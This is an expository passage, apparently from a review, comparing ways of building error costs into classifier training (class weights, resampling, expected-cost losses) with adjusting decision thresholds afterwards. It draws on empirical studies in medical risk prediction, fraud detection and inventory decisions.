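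Without that record, people will misread the outputs. A doctor might tell a patient that the chance of pneumonia is 50% when it is 10%. Staff might also apply the hospital's threshold of 0.10 to the weighted outputs, counting the factor of 9 twice, once in training and once in the threshold. An output of 0.10 corresponds to a true probability of 1.2%, so they would be acting as if a missed case were 81 times as bad as a false alarm.

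Weights are harder to undo when they differ from one example to the next. In a simplified version of Elkan's example, suppose approving a fraudulent card payment costs its full amount and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. The cost ratio is then 10 to 1 for a $200 payment and 100 to 1 for a $2,000 payment. With these ratios as weights, a $2,000 payment with a 1% chance of fraud gets an output of 50%, while a $200 payment with a 5% chance gets 34%. The outputs no longer rank payments by probability of fraud, and recovering the probabilities requires knowing each payment's weight.

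### Do trained models follow the formula?

Caplin and colleagues tested the formula, which describes an ideal model, on real networks by repeating the CheXNet pneumonia task with 112,120 chest X-rays and cost ratios of 1 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. They trained 400 networks for each ratio and, for each X-ray, averaged the outputs of the 80 networks that had it in their test set. They then sorted the X-rays into ten groups by output and compared each group's outputs with its actual rate of pneumonia. At 1 to 1, the outputs matched the actual rates. At 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, they were far too high but close to what the formula predicted, and applying the inverse formula corrected them. Caplin and colleagues think the averaging probably helped, since single networks of this kind can be overconfident.

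Also in 2022, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, fitted logistic regression models to data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. They balanced the training data by undersampling, duplication or SMOTE. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to the log-odds of every prediction to make the predictions right on average. A negative intercept means that the model overestimates risk. Balancing these data amounts to a weight of 4.2 on the malignant cases, so the formula predicts an intercept of −ln 4.2, or −1.44. The intercepts were between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing and close to zero without it. Every version ranked the women about equally well, with an AUC of 0.79 or 0.80.

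The simulations also agree with the formula. With 10% positive cases, the formula predicts an intercept of −2.2, and the median intercepts were −2.1 or lower. With 1% positive cases, it predicts −4.6, and the medians were −4.5 or lower. Refitting the intercept on the original data removed nearly all of the error, except in a model with 24 predictors that had only about 25 positive and 25 negative training cases after undersampling.

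Newer studies cover more kinds of model, and the formula predicts their results less accurately. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models for ten clinical data sets with 605,842 patients in all. The table compares some of their calibration intercepts with the values the formula predicts from the class proportions. Without resampling, all four models had intercepts between −0.20 and 0.05.

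| Task and model | Predicted | Undersampling | Duplication | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care, gradient boosting | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

Undersampling shifted every model's outputs by roughly the predicted amount. Duplication and SMOTE sometimes shifted the last two models' outputs much less. Both models are ensembles of decision trees, which sort patients into small groups through a series of yes-or-no questions. A flexible tree can put a sick patient in a group alone, and that group is 100% ill whether it holds one copy of the patient or nine, which may be why duplicating patients sometimes has so little effect.

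Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar difference in tree ensembles trained on five public data sets. The average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed rates was 0.052 with ordinary training, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with duplication and 0.186 with undersampling. On the most unbalanced data set, with 70 negatives for each positive, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a comparison model trained on equally few cases did just as badly. But that comparison set was also balanced, so the shift in the formula could explain both results.

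If a weight shifts a model's probabilities less than predicted, the inverse formula corrects too much. When Liu applied it to gradient boosting after SMOTE, the average gap rose from 0.090 to 0.096, and on one data set it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. Isotonic regression cut the average gap to 0.026. Liu attributes the formula's failure to SMOTE changing what positive cases look like, whereas the formula assumes that only their number changes. This can't be the whole explanation, because plain duplication leaves the cases' appearance unchanged and also fell far short of the predicted shift in the intensive care data. Someone who finds a weight of 9 in a training script should therefore compare the model's outputs with real outcomes before dividing the odds by 9.

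Few developers make that comparison. Intharah and colleagues reviewed 71 empirical studies of methods for unbalanced data, and none of the studies reported calibration. They also describe simulations, published by Carriero and colleagues in 2025, in which recalibration could not always repair the damage from resampling. Some new medical models still overestimate risk. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a Vietnamese study from October 2026, reports calibration intercepts from −1.00 to −1.91 and attributes them to aggressive class balancing, though its test set included only 13 deaths.

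### What the inverse formula can't restore

Even when a model's outputs reflect the full weight, the inverse formula is exact only if the model has learned the reweighted data perfectly, as *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) points out. Otherwise, the formula carries the model's errors into the corrected probabilities and enlarges them when the outputs are high. Suppose the correct output for a patient is 90%, which the formula converts to the true probability of 50%. If the model gives 95% instead, the formula returns 68%.

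A heavy weight can also change how much a model learns. In *Modeling Machine Learning* (2022), Caplin, Martin and Marx trained pneumonia-detection networks at weight ratios of about 2.3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. They removed the distortion with the inverse formula and scored each set of outputs under all three weighted losses. The networks with the lightest weight scored best every time, even under the 99 to 1 loss. The heaviest weight raised the loss by only 0.3% to 0.4%, but the pattern was statistically significant. A hospital that considered a missed case 99 times as bad as a false alarm would still have done slightly better to train at the lowest ratio and correct the outputs afterwards.

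Undersampling discards information more directly, but it could in theory improve a model's ranking. It spreads low probabilities apart, so that patients at 2% and 3% get outputs of 16% and 22%, but the smaller training set makes the outputs noisier. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, show that the ranking improves for cases where the spreading outweighs the extra noise. In one simulation with 5% positive cases, 89% of the test cases met this condition, and among them the rank correlation between the outputs and the true probabilities rose from 0.30 to 0.75.

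Resampling seems to improve AUC only rarely in practice. Andersen and colleagues found a clear gain in only one model, a random forest that predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million intensive care readings. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91. Across all their models, resampling left the AUC about the same or slightly lower.

### Training directly on the cost of decisions

With an expected-cost loss, engineers train on the hospital's costs themselves. They treat the output *q* as the chance that the hospital treats the patient. An ill patient then adds 9(1 − *q*) to the loss and a healthy one adds *q*, so the expected loss is

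9*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 9*p* + (1 − 10*p*)*q*.

This is a straight line in *q*, so its lowest point is at one end. The best output is 0 if *p* is below 0.10, because the line slopes upward, and 1 if *p* is above 0.10. When both errors cost the same, this loss is the absolute difference, which Buja and colleagues showed is not proper.

The ideal model under this loss makes the right decision for every patient at 9 to 1, but its outputs give only that decision. Patients at 11% and 95% both get a 1, and patients at 0.1% and 9% both get a 0. If the doctors switch to 4 to 1, the hospital should stop treating patients between 10% and 20%, but it can't identify them from the outputs. No formula can recover the probabilities from these outputs, and Caplin and colleagues' method doesn't apply because it requires each output to correspond to a single probability.

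Relabelling loses the probabilities in a similar way. Ling and Sheng describe the best-known version, MetaCost, which Domingos introduced in 1999. It first trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and averages their predictions to estimate each training patient's probability of pneumonia. It then replaces the true labels with the decisions that have the lowest expected cost. With error costs of 9 to 1, every patient above 10% is labelled "pneumonia", including the healthy ones. An ordinary classifier trained on these labels learns only whether a patient's estimated risk is above 10%, because a patient at 15% has the same label as one at 95%. Engineers who want the probabilities later need to save the estimates from the first step.

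Weighted log loss leaves the probabilities recoverable, but it is also closely tied to the cost of decisions. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2010) shows that it is a tight upper bound on that cost. With base-2 logarithms, the weighted loss for an ill patient with an output of *q* is −9 log₂ *q*. When *q* is below 0.5, the hospital would miss the case, and the loss is more than the cost of 9. When *q* is above 0.5, the cost is zero and the loss is still positive. The same holds for healthy patients with a cost of 1, so reducing the weighted loss also limits the cost of the decisions.

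Real models trained on an expected-cost loss rarely output only zeros and ones. Most produce *q* by passing a score through an S-shaped curve that never reaches 0 or 1, and engineers usually stop training long before the scores become extreme. Until then, the outputs still reflect risk to some extent, because training moves a patient's score at a rate proportional to (10*p* − 1) × *q*(1 − *q*). When two patients have the same output, the score of one whose risk *p* is 95% moves 17 times as fast as the score of one whose risk is 15%.

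Suppose every output starts at 50% and training can adjust each patient's score separately. By the time the output for the patient at 95% reaches 84%, the output for the patient at 15% has reached 53%. After ten times as much training, the outputs are 99% and 75%, and with unlimited training both approach 100%. The outputs rank the patients correctly throughout, but their values depend on when training stopped, so engineers can't convert them back into probabilities from the cost ratio alone. Engineers can still recalibrate the model on held-out patients while its outputs differ, but once the outputs for patients at 15% and 95% are indistinguishable, recalibration can only give both patients the average rate of their group.

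## Which approach has led to cheaper decisions in direct comparisons?

Elkan recommended training a model in the ordinary way and then applying a threshold, because he thought weighting or resampling the data hardly changes what common methods learn. If he was right, building error costs into training has no advantage over using a threshold, and it makes the outputs harder to interpret. Researchers have since tested this by training the same kinds of model both ways and comparing the results on new cases.

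### Elkan's argument and the first tests

Elkan's argument covered two popular methods of the time, naive Bayes and decision trees. Naive Bayes estimates how common each finding is among sick patients and among healthy ones, then combines these figures with the overall rate of illness. If engineers delete eight in nine healthy patients at random, the overall rate changes but the other figures stay about the same, so using a different threshold would have had the same effect.

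Naive Bayes tends to give poor probabilities. It treats findings as independent, so fever and chills count as two separate pieces of evidence and the output ends up too close to 0 or 1. It usually still ranks patients correctly, so Elkan advised finding the best threshold by trial instead of relying on the formula.

A decision tree grows by choosing, at each step, the question that best separates sick patients from healthy ones. Elkan proved that, under one measure of separation, the proportion of sick patients doesn't affect which question is chosen, and he expected it to have little effect under other measures because they are similar. The proportion matters much more for pruning, which removes branches after the tree is grown. When few patients were ill, the widely used program C4.5 often pruned the tree to a single group and classified everyone as healthy. Elkan therefore preferred to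 leave trees unpruned and smooth their probabilities. For example, if only three patients reach a group and all three are ill, smoothing gives the group an 80% probability of illness instead of 100%.

Zhao (2007), in *Instance weighting versus threshold adjusting for cost-sensitive classification*, tested six methods on 13 public data sets, with cost ratios of 1 to 5, 1 to 1 and 5 to 1. For each trained model, he drew an ROC curve, which plots, at every threshold, the share of sick patients the model catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags. The curve depends only on how the model ranks patients. If weighting raises all the outputs without changing their order, the curve stays the same, and moving the threshold would have the same effect.

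Changing the cost ratio barely moved the curves for naive Bayes and moved those for logistic regression and neural networks only slightly. It greatly changed the curves for decision trees and two related methods that learn rules and lookup tables. For each of these methods, every curve was best over some range of thresholds. Zhao gives two reasons. Weighting leads the algorithm to choose different questions, and a tree that sorts patients into ten groups can output at most ten different probabilities, which limits how finely its threshold can be adjusted. He recommended weights for these three methods and threshold adjustment for the other three.

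This contradicts Elkan less than it seems to. Zhao kept the software's default settings, which prune trees, so he did not test the unpruned trees Elkan prefers. He also compared curves instead of adding up the cost of decisions, and left ensembles of trees for later work.

Engineers can search the training data for the threshold that gives the lowest cost, rather than calculate it from the costs. A search can compensate for poor calibration. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-Sensitive*, Sheng and Ling (2006) found that searching almost always led to cheaper decisions than calculating the threshold or using the other methods they tried for making an ordinary classifier take account of costs.

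### Nine business data sets

In *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) ran a much broader comparison on nine public data sets covering payment fraud, direct marketing, service cancellations and loans. Each had between 7,032 and 590,540 cases, of which 0.16% to 27% were positive.

The costs varied from case to case. In the fraud data, for example, investigating a payment costs 10 whether or not it is fraudulent, and missing a fraud costs the amount of the payment. A company should therefore investigate a payment of 200 if the probability of fraud is above 5%, and a payment of 1,000 if it is above 1%.

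Vanderschueren and colleagues trained logistic regression, neural networks and gradient boosting with three losses each: ordinary log loss, log loss weighted by each case's costs, and an expected-cost loss. They turned the outputs into decisions using nine threshold rules, for a total of 81 combinations. Four rules calculated thresholds from the costs, either for each case or from average costs, with and without recalibration. Three used the threshold that worked best on held-out data. One of the last two used the share of positive cases as the threshold, and the other used the default of 0.5.

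The table shows some of the savings scores, averaged over the data sets. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than acting on every case or on none, whichever is cheaper. The last column gives the Brier score before and after recalibration.

| Model and training loss | Cut-off of 0.5 | Threshold for each case | The same, after recalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.07, 0.07 |
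| Logistic regression, weighted | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.16, 0.07 |
| Logistic regression, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24, 0.08 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.07, 0.07 |
| Neural network, weighted | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.16, 0.07 |
| Neural network, expected cost | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.23, 0.07 |
| Gradient boosting, ordinary | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.07, 0.07 |
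| Gradient boosting, weighted | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13, 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting, expected cost | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.19, 0.08 |

The ordinary neural network saved 0.12 with a cut-off of 0.5, which ignores the costs. The same model, with the same probabilities, saved 0.41 with a threshold for each case. The weighted network, which had the costs built into its training, saved 0.40 with a cut-off of 0.5. The difference of 0.01 is weak evidence of which approach is better, especially as the published averages have no margins of error.

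Using the costs in both training and the decision threshold could be almost as bad as ignoring them. When Vanderschueren and colleagues applied a threshold for each case to the weighted network's raw outputs, its savings fell from 0.40 to 0.13. Setting the threshold at the share of positive cases, another common way to favour the rarer class, was even worse. Savings were −0.66 for the weighted network and −1.33 for weighted logistic regression, so a blanket policy would have been cheaper than either.

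Once the ordinary model had a suitable threshold, only logistic regression benefited from including costs in training. Its savings rose from 0.36 to 0.38 with the expected-cost loss, while the more flexible models did best with ordinary training. In some cases neither approach helped. On one of the direct-marketing data sets, the cost-trained models ranked people hardly better than chance and saved nothing on average under any of the nine rules.

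The expected-cost loss did have the practical advantage that the choice of threshold hardly mattered. Logistic regression trained this way saved 0.37 or 0.38 under all nine rules, so a company that chose a poor threshold would have lost little. This is probably because the loss pushes outputs toward 0 and 1, which would also make the model hard to adapt if the costs changed.

#### What recalibration recovered

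Recalibration by isotonic regression left the ordinary models' Brier scores at 0.07, which suggests that these models were already well calibrated. It lowered the cost-trained models' scores from 0.13–0.24 to 0.07 or 0.08. Even so, with a threshold for each case, the weighted network saved only 0.36 after recalibration, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary network.

Weights that vary from case to case probably explain part of this gap, because they can distort how the network ranks cases by risk, and recalibration can't correct that. Vanderschueren and colleagues also trained the network with one average weight for each class, which in principle preserves the ranking. After recalibration, that network saved 0.40 with a separate threshold for each case.

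#### A measure that favours cost-trained models

By another of their measures, average expected cost, the cost-trained models did better than the ordinary ones, in most cases by a statistically significant margin. But this measure counts an output of 5% as a decision to act 5% of the time. Suppose a payment of 1,000 has a 5% chance of being fraudulent. A company with an accurate probability would investigate every such payment, at a cost of 10 each. Under this measure, the company investigates only one in twenty, and the average cost is 48 per payment. Accurate probabilities therefore score worse because of a decision rule that no company needs to follow.

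Vanderschueren and colleagues conclude that the threshold matters more than the training loss. They cite two earlier comparisons of boosting methods with fixed cost ratios that reached the same conclusion. In contrast, *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* favours weighted training, based on several real data sets and an analysis of misspecified models.

### Why a heavy weight might hinder learning

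Autor and colleagues argue that building error costs into training can make a model worse, even when judged by the weighted loss it was trained on. They divide a model's task into learning, which means extracting information from an X-ray that separates patients with different risks, and choosing, which means turning that information into an output. A weight of 99 on pneumonia gives the right incentive for choosing, since a cut-off of 0.5 then acts as a threshold of 0.01. But the weight also changes how much the loss falls when the model learns something new.

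Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 50% chance of pneumonia, and further training could separate them into half at 30% risk and half at 70%. With ordinary log loss, the outputs would move from 50% to 30% and 70%, and the loss would fall noticeably. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, the outputs would only move from 99% to about 98% and 99.6%, so the loss would hardly fall.

To put numbers on this, let *w*₁ be the weight on sick patients and *w*₀ the weight on healthy ones. If a patient's probability of pneumonia is *p* and the model gives the best output *q* for those weights, the expected loss that remains is

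−*w*₁ *p* ln *q* − *w*₀ (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*), where *q* = *w*₁*p* / [*w*₁*p* + *w*₀(1 − *p*)].

Autor and colleagues make the two weights add up to 1, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 in ordinary training and 0.99 and 0.01 at a ratio of 99 to 1. The table shows how much the average loss falls when a model learns to split a group in two.

| What the model learns | Ordinary training | Weighted 99 to 1 |
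|---|---|---|
| Half of the patients at 50% are at 30%, the rest at 70% | 0.041 | 0.0017 |
| Half of the patients at 1% are at 0.5%, the rest at 1.5% | 0.00066 | 0.00068 |

The weight cuts the reward for the first discovery by a factor of about 25. Multiplying both weights by 25 would not help, because engineers would then have to shrink the training algorithm's steps, which would cancel the increase. If all the weight is on pneumonia, the best output is 100% for everyone, so there is no reward for learning anything.

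These figures don't prove that weighting leads to worse decisions. A hospital with a threshold of 1% makes the same decision for patients at 30% and at 70%, so a loss that ignores the difference matches the hospital's costs. Near 1%, where the decision changes, the two losses give about the same incentive to learn. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting increases the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, and that it could work better when the initial learning is very easy.

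Ordinary training could still have an advantage if it leads a network to learn features that are useful at every level of risk. For example, a pattern that separates patients at 30% risk from those at 70% might also help separate those at 0.5% from those at 1.5%. This depends on the data and the network, so only experiments can settle it.

### Experiments with X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues trained networks to classify chest X-rays by their findings. They used the 91,324 images in a public collection that had a single label, counting "no finding" as a label. They put 70% of these images in the training set and 20% in the test set. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, a network related to those used in language models, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 categories.

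In most of the experiments, Autor and colleagues gave one category 99 times the weight of any other. For the X-rays, that category was pneumonia or one of three other findings. For the photographs, it was the hardest category in each collection, cats in one and maple trees in the other. In a further X-ray experiment, they weighted every finding by its rarity.

They trained five networks with each set of weights and five without weights. They then adjusted the outputs of the unweighted networks with the distortion formula so that both groups had the same target. They compared the groups by the weighted loss and by decision utility, which counts correct classifications and gives the important category its extra weight. The table gives averages over the five runs.

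| Emphasised category | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in decision utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
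| All findings, by rarity | 0.723 | 0.696 | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons. In every comparison except infiltration, the worst of the five unweighted runs had a lower weighted loss than the best weighted run. This is surprising because the weighted networks trained on that loss.

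The decisions improved much less than the loss. For cats, loss fell by 27.3%, but utility rose only from 0.988 to 0.989. Both networks classified nearly all the photographs correctly, and a better probability changes a decision only if it moves the case across a decision boundary. For two of the X-ray findings, average utility was the same to three decimal places.

### How strong is the evidence against weighting?

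Autor and colleagues tested each X-ray network after each of 40 passes through the training data and reported its best result on the test set. A hospital couldn't do this, because it would have to choose when to stop before seeing the test results. Both approaches had this advantage. For pneumonia, the adjusted outputs had the lower weighted loss after every pass in every run, so the choice of stopping point can't explain the difference.

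The gains in utility are less certain. The test set contained roughly 55 pneumonia images, judging by their share of the training data, and each counted as much as 99 others, so a few images could noticeably change the score. The pass with the best utility also didn't always have the best weighted loss. The lowest pneumonia utility among the adjusted runs, 0.296, equaled the highest among the weighted runs.

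#### Extreme weights and many categories

The 99 to 1 ratio used in the experiments is about 15 times the average ratio implied by radiologists' behaviour. The lecture slides *Roy Models Part 2* (Autor, 2026) describe work by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, who studied 4.7 million chest X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists in the US veterans' health system. They estimated that the average radiologist acts as if a missed pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm, with most radiologists between 5.6 and 7.9.

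The number of categories may also matter. When Caplin, Martin and Marx trained networks only to detect whether pneumonia was present, weighting did small but statistically significant harm. Autor and colleagues infer that weighting does more harm as the prediction problem becomes more complex. But pneumonia was also rarer in their experiment, because they had removed X-rays with more than one finding. It appeared in about 0.3% of their training images, compared with about 1% of the full collection. For a hospital that only has to decide whether to treat pneumonia, at 9 to 1, the earlier experiment is more relevant, and it suggests that weighting would do only a little harm.

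#### Two explanations for the same result

The rarity of pneumonia suggests another explanation for the result. The training set held only about 190 pneumonia images, but because they were weighted 99 to 1, they carried nearly a quarter of the total weight. A network could easily fit chance details of so few images, which would make its predictions for new patients less accurate.

Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from statistics, that unnecessary weights make estimates less precise. They reject it because they would then expect ordinary training to win even without adjustment, whereas weighted training clearly beat the unadjusted outputs. This argument isn't convincing, because unadjusted outputs are ordinary probabilities and will score badly on a weighted loss however precise they are. Less precise estimates could therefore produce the same pattern, with weighted training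 ahead of unadjusted outputs and behind adjusted ones.

Experiments with more data could help separate the two explanations. More pneumonia images should reduce the problem if it comes from chance details in a few images, but it could persist with a much larger collection if it comes from the reduced reward for learning. The networks used standard training settings throughout, so separate tuning might narrow the gap.

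Weighted training beat unadjusted outputs on both weighted loss and decision utility, so a hospital that can't adjust its model's outputs or threshold would still do better training with weights than ignoring error costs.

### Newer evidence from 2026

*Misaligned by Design* is still a working paper. Autor's MIT publication list, which includes papers from as late as March 2026, dates it November 2025. His February 2026 lecture slides repeat its claims without new results. No independent team appears to have published a replication.

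Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, reach a conclusion that limits the paper's advice, though they are not replying to it. They consider models that give a coarse prediction, which people combine with their own checks and other information, and find that training these models for the greatest overall accuracy is generally not the best choice. For example, if doctors already recognise obvious pneumonia, a simple warning light designed around the cases they find hard would be more useful than one trained for overall accuracy. The result matters most for systems that output only a few categories, because a calibrated probability leaves more room for doctors to add what they know.

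*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) is the most recent direct comparison. It studies errors whose costs depend on how clear-cut a case is. Under its formula, for example, letting through a comment that ten out of ten people consider toxic costs about seven times as much as letting through one that six out of ten consider toxic. For blood pressure, the cost of an error is the reading's distance from the diagnostic limit of 130.

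In theory, costs like these favour training with weights. Suppose that 60% of people with the same age and other recorded features have a blood pressure of 125, and the other 40% have 150. An ordinary model gives them all a 40% chance of high blood pressure and, at a cut-off of 0.5, classifies them as normal. The average cost is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Classifying them all as high would cost 0.6 × 5 = 3. Weighted training can learn to classify them as high because the people at 150 count four times as much as those at 125, whereas the probability alone doesn't show how far each person is from the limit.

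The results were mixed. The table gives the cost of each model's errors as a percentage of the cost if every decision were wrong, averaged over ten runs. The adjusted threshold is a version of Elkan's method.

| Task | Ordinary training | Weighted training | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 1.76 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Injured turkeys in barn photographs | 4.16 | 3.55 | 3.67 |
| High blood pressure | 14.83 | 14.46 | 15.29 |
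| Wild or cultivated plants | 10.39 | 11.08 | 10.38 |
| Artificial data | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Weighting reduced the cost for turkeys by about 15% and raised it for plants by about 7%, while the differences for comments and blood pressure were negligible. Adjusting the threshold did almost as well as weighting for turkeys and made little difference for plants. Kang and Mussmann also tried several ways of resampling by cost, but none consistently improved results on the real data.

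Improving the model had a larger effect. The image results in the table come from networks in which only the final layer was newly trained. When Kang and Mussmann retrained the whole network, the cost for turkeys fell from 4.16 to 2.27 without any weighting. For the plants, weighting had raised the cost before retraining, but afterward it lowered the cost from 9.34 to 8.77.

One possible reason for the inconsistent results is that weights in the training loss can lose their effect during training. Kang and Mussmann cite a 2019 finding by Byrd and Lipton that this happens in very flexible networks when the training data are separable (a model can classify every example correctly).

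Kang and Mussmann suggest that including error costs in training helps when a model can predict the size of the cost from its inputs. They had no direct measure of this, so they present it only as a hypothesis. The artificial data fit the hypothesis well, because the inputs in those data determine the costs almost completely. On those data, weighting cut the cost of errors by 20%, and a model trained to predict the cost difference between the two actions cut it by about half, from 0.50 to 0.26.

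## When does training on the cost of decisions do better?

The strongest argument for including error costs in training applies when a model is too simple to learn every difference between patients. The training loss then determines which differences it learns. With log loss, the model may learn differences that affect no decision and miss others that do.

### A model that can learn only one distinction

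Suppose half of the hospital's patients are clear cases, with a true pneumonia risk of either 50% or 90%, and the other half are borderline, with a risk of either 2% or 18%. Within each half, the two risk levels are equally common. The model can separate clear cases from borderline ones, but it can make only one further split, like a decision tree limited to three groups. If it splits the clear cases, every borderline patient gets a predicted risk of 10%, the average for that half. If it splits the borderline cases, every clear case gets the average of 70%.

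| | Model splits the clear cases | Model splits the borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in log loss within that half | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cost per clear case at 9 to 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Cost per borderline case at 9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Cost per patient overall | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Log loss falls more when the model splits the clear cases, so ordinary training leads to that split. But the hospital treats everyone above 10%, so it treats all the clear cases either way. The borderline patients all stay at the 10% threshold, where treating them costs 0.90 each and leaving them untreated costs 9 × 0.10, which is also 0.90. If the model splits the borderline patients instead, the hospital can leave those at 2% untreated, at a cost of 0.18 each, and treat those at 18%, at a cost of 0.82 each, which lowers the average cost per borderline patient to 0.50.

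The model that splits the clear cases is perfectly calibrated, but it gives patients at 2% and 18% the same output, so no threshold or recalibration can separate them. Training on the expected cost would lead to the better split, which is between the borderline patients. Giving pneumonia cases a weight of 9 would too, because splitting the borderline patients reduces the weighted log loss by 0.22, compared with 0.14 for splitting the clear cases. A proper loss tailored to thresholds near 0.10 could lead to the same split while still training the model to output probabilities.

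This advantage depends on the cost ratio. Suppose the hospital uses the same two models to decide on a risky treatment, where a false alarm costs 7 and a missed case costs 3, so the threshold is now 0.70. With either model, the hospital leaves every borderline patient untreated, at an average cost of 0.30. The model trained on log loss also splits the clear cases, which now cuts their average cost from 2.10 to 1.10. Overall, that model costs 0.70 per patient and the one trained for 9 to 1 costs 1.20.

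Even a small change in the cost ratio can remove the advantage. At 4 to 1, the threshold is 20%, so the hospital treats all the clear cases and none of the borderline ones, and both models lead to the same error costs. Splitting the borderline patients lowers costs only at thresholds between 2% and 18%.

### What theorems show about right and wrong models

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves general results about the two approaches for decisions that vary smoothly, such as how much stock to order. Suppose a shop loses 5 on each crate it fails to sell and 1 on each crate it runs short. Its best order is the amount that demand stays below on 1 day in 6, because 1 / (1 + 5) = 1/6.

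The shop's model assumes that demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 crate, so training estimates only the average. If the assumption is right, the best order is 0.97 crates below the average. When the shop applies costs at decision time, it estimates the average from past demand and subtracts 0.97. When it builds costs into training, it picks the value of the average that would have led to the lowest costs on past days.

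When the model's form is right, both methods approach the best order as data accumulate, but applying the costs at decision time gets there faster than building them into training. Elmachtoub and colleagues show that, with enough data, applying them at decision time gives lower average regret and is no more likely to exceed any given level of regret. Near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the error in the estimated parameters, and with plenty of data no standard method estimates them more precisely than maximum likelihood, which for a classifier means minimising log loss.

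In the shop's case, training on costs leads to about 2.2 times as much average regret as the ordinary estimate. Training on costs uses little more than whether each day's demand was above or below the order, while the ordinary estimate also uses the size of the difference.

Training on costs does better when the model's form is wrong. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2 crates, so the best order is 1.93 below the average. Ordinary training estimates the average accurately, but the shop still subtracts only 0.97, however much data it has. Training on costs gives an estimate of the average that is 0.97 too low, so the shop orders the right amount after subtracting. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, with a misspecified model and unlimited data, using costs in training never leads to higher regret than using them only at decision time.

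This correction, too, works for only one cost ratio. If running short came to cost five times as much as ordering too much, the best order would be 1.93 crates above the average. The shop with the accurate average would order 0.97 crates above it, while the shop with the distorted estimate would order exactly the average and miss the best order by twice as much.

#### Models that are slightly wrong

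Under the 2023 theorems, even a tiny error in a model's form reverses the ranking once there is enough data, and real models are never exactly right. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues therefore studied limited amounts of data in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025). They found that including costs in training makes high regret less likely when the model is wrong enough to affect decisions substantially. When the model is nearly right, applying costs at decision time can still be safer.

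*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares the error from a model having the wrong form with the error from limited data, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Applying costs at decision time gives lower regret when the error from the wrong form is much smaller, and building them into training gives lower regret when it is much larger. When the two errors are similar, either approach can do better, though building costs into training did better in the paper's simulated stock-ordering problems.

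More data can therefore favour building error costs into the training loss. Suppose a model's wrong form causes an error of 0.05. With 100 examples, the error from limited data might be about 0.10, which is large enough to hide the error from the wrong form. With 10,000 examples, it would be about 0.01, and most of the error would come from the wrong form.

But a wrong form doesn't always harm decisions. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the true distribution is lopsided and the model assumes a symmetrical bell curve. The mismatch mostly shifts the average, which the model can adjust, so it has almost no effect on the decision.

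These theorems don't directly cover a choice between treating and not treating, which jumps from one option to the other. The closest result, by Hu and colleagues in 2022, concerns costs that add up in proportion to each choice. According to *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026), they showed that ordinary squared-error training can learn good decisions faster than training on costs when the model's form is right. This suggests that training on costs is mainly useful when the model's form is wrong.

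### Routes, budgets and other combined decisions

Many decisions involve more than comparing one probability with a threshold. A delivery company might predict the travel time on every road and give the predictions to a solver, a program that finds the quickest route. Researchers call this design predict-then-optimize. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), the design remains dominant in many applications.

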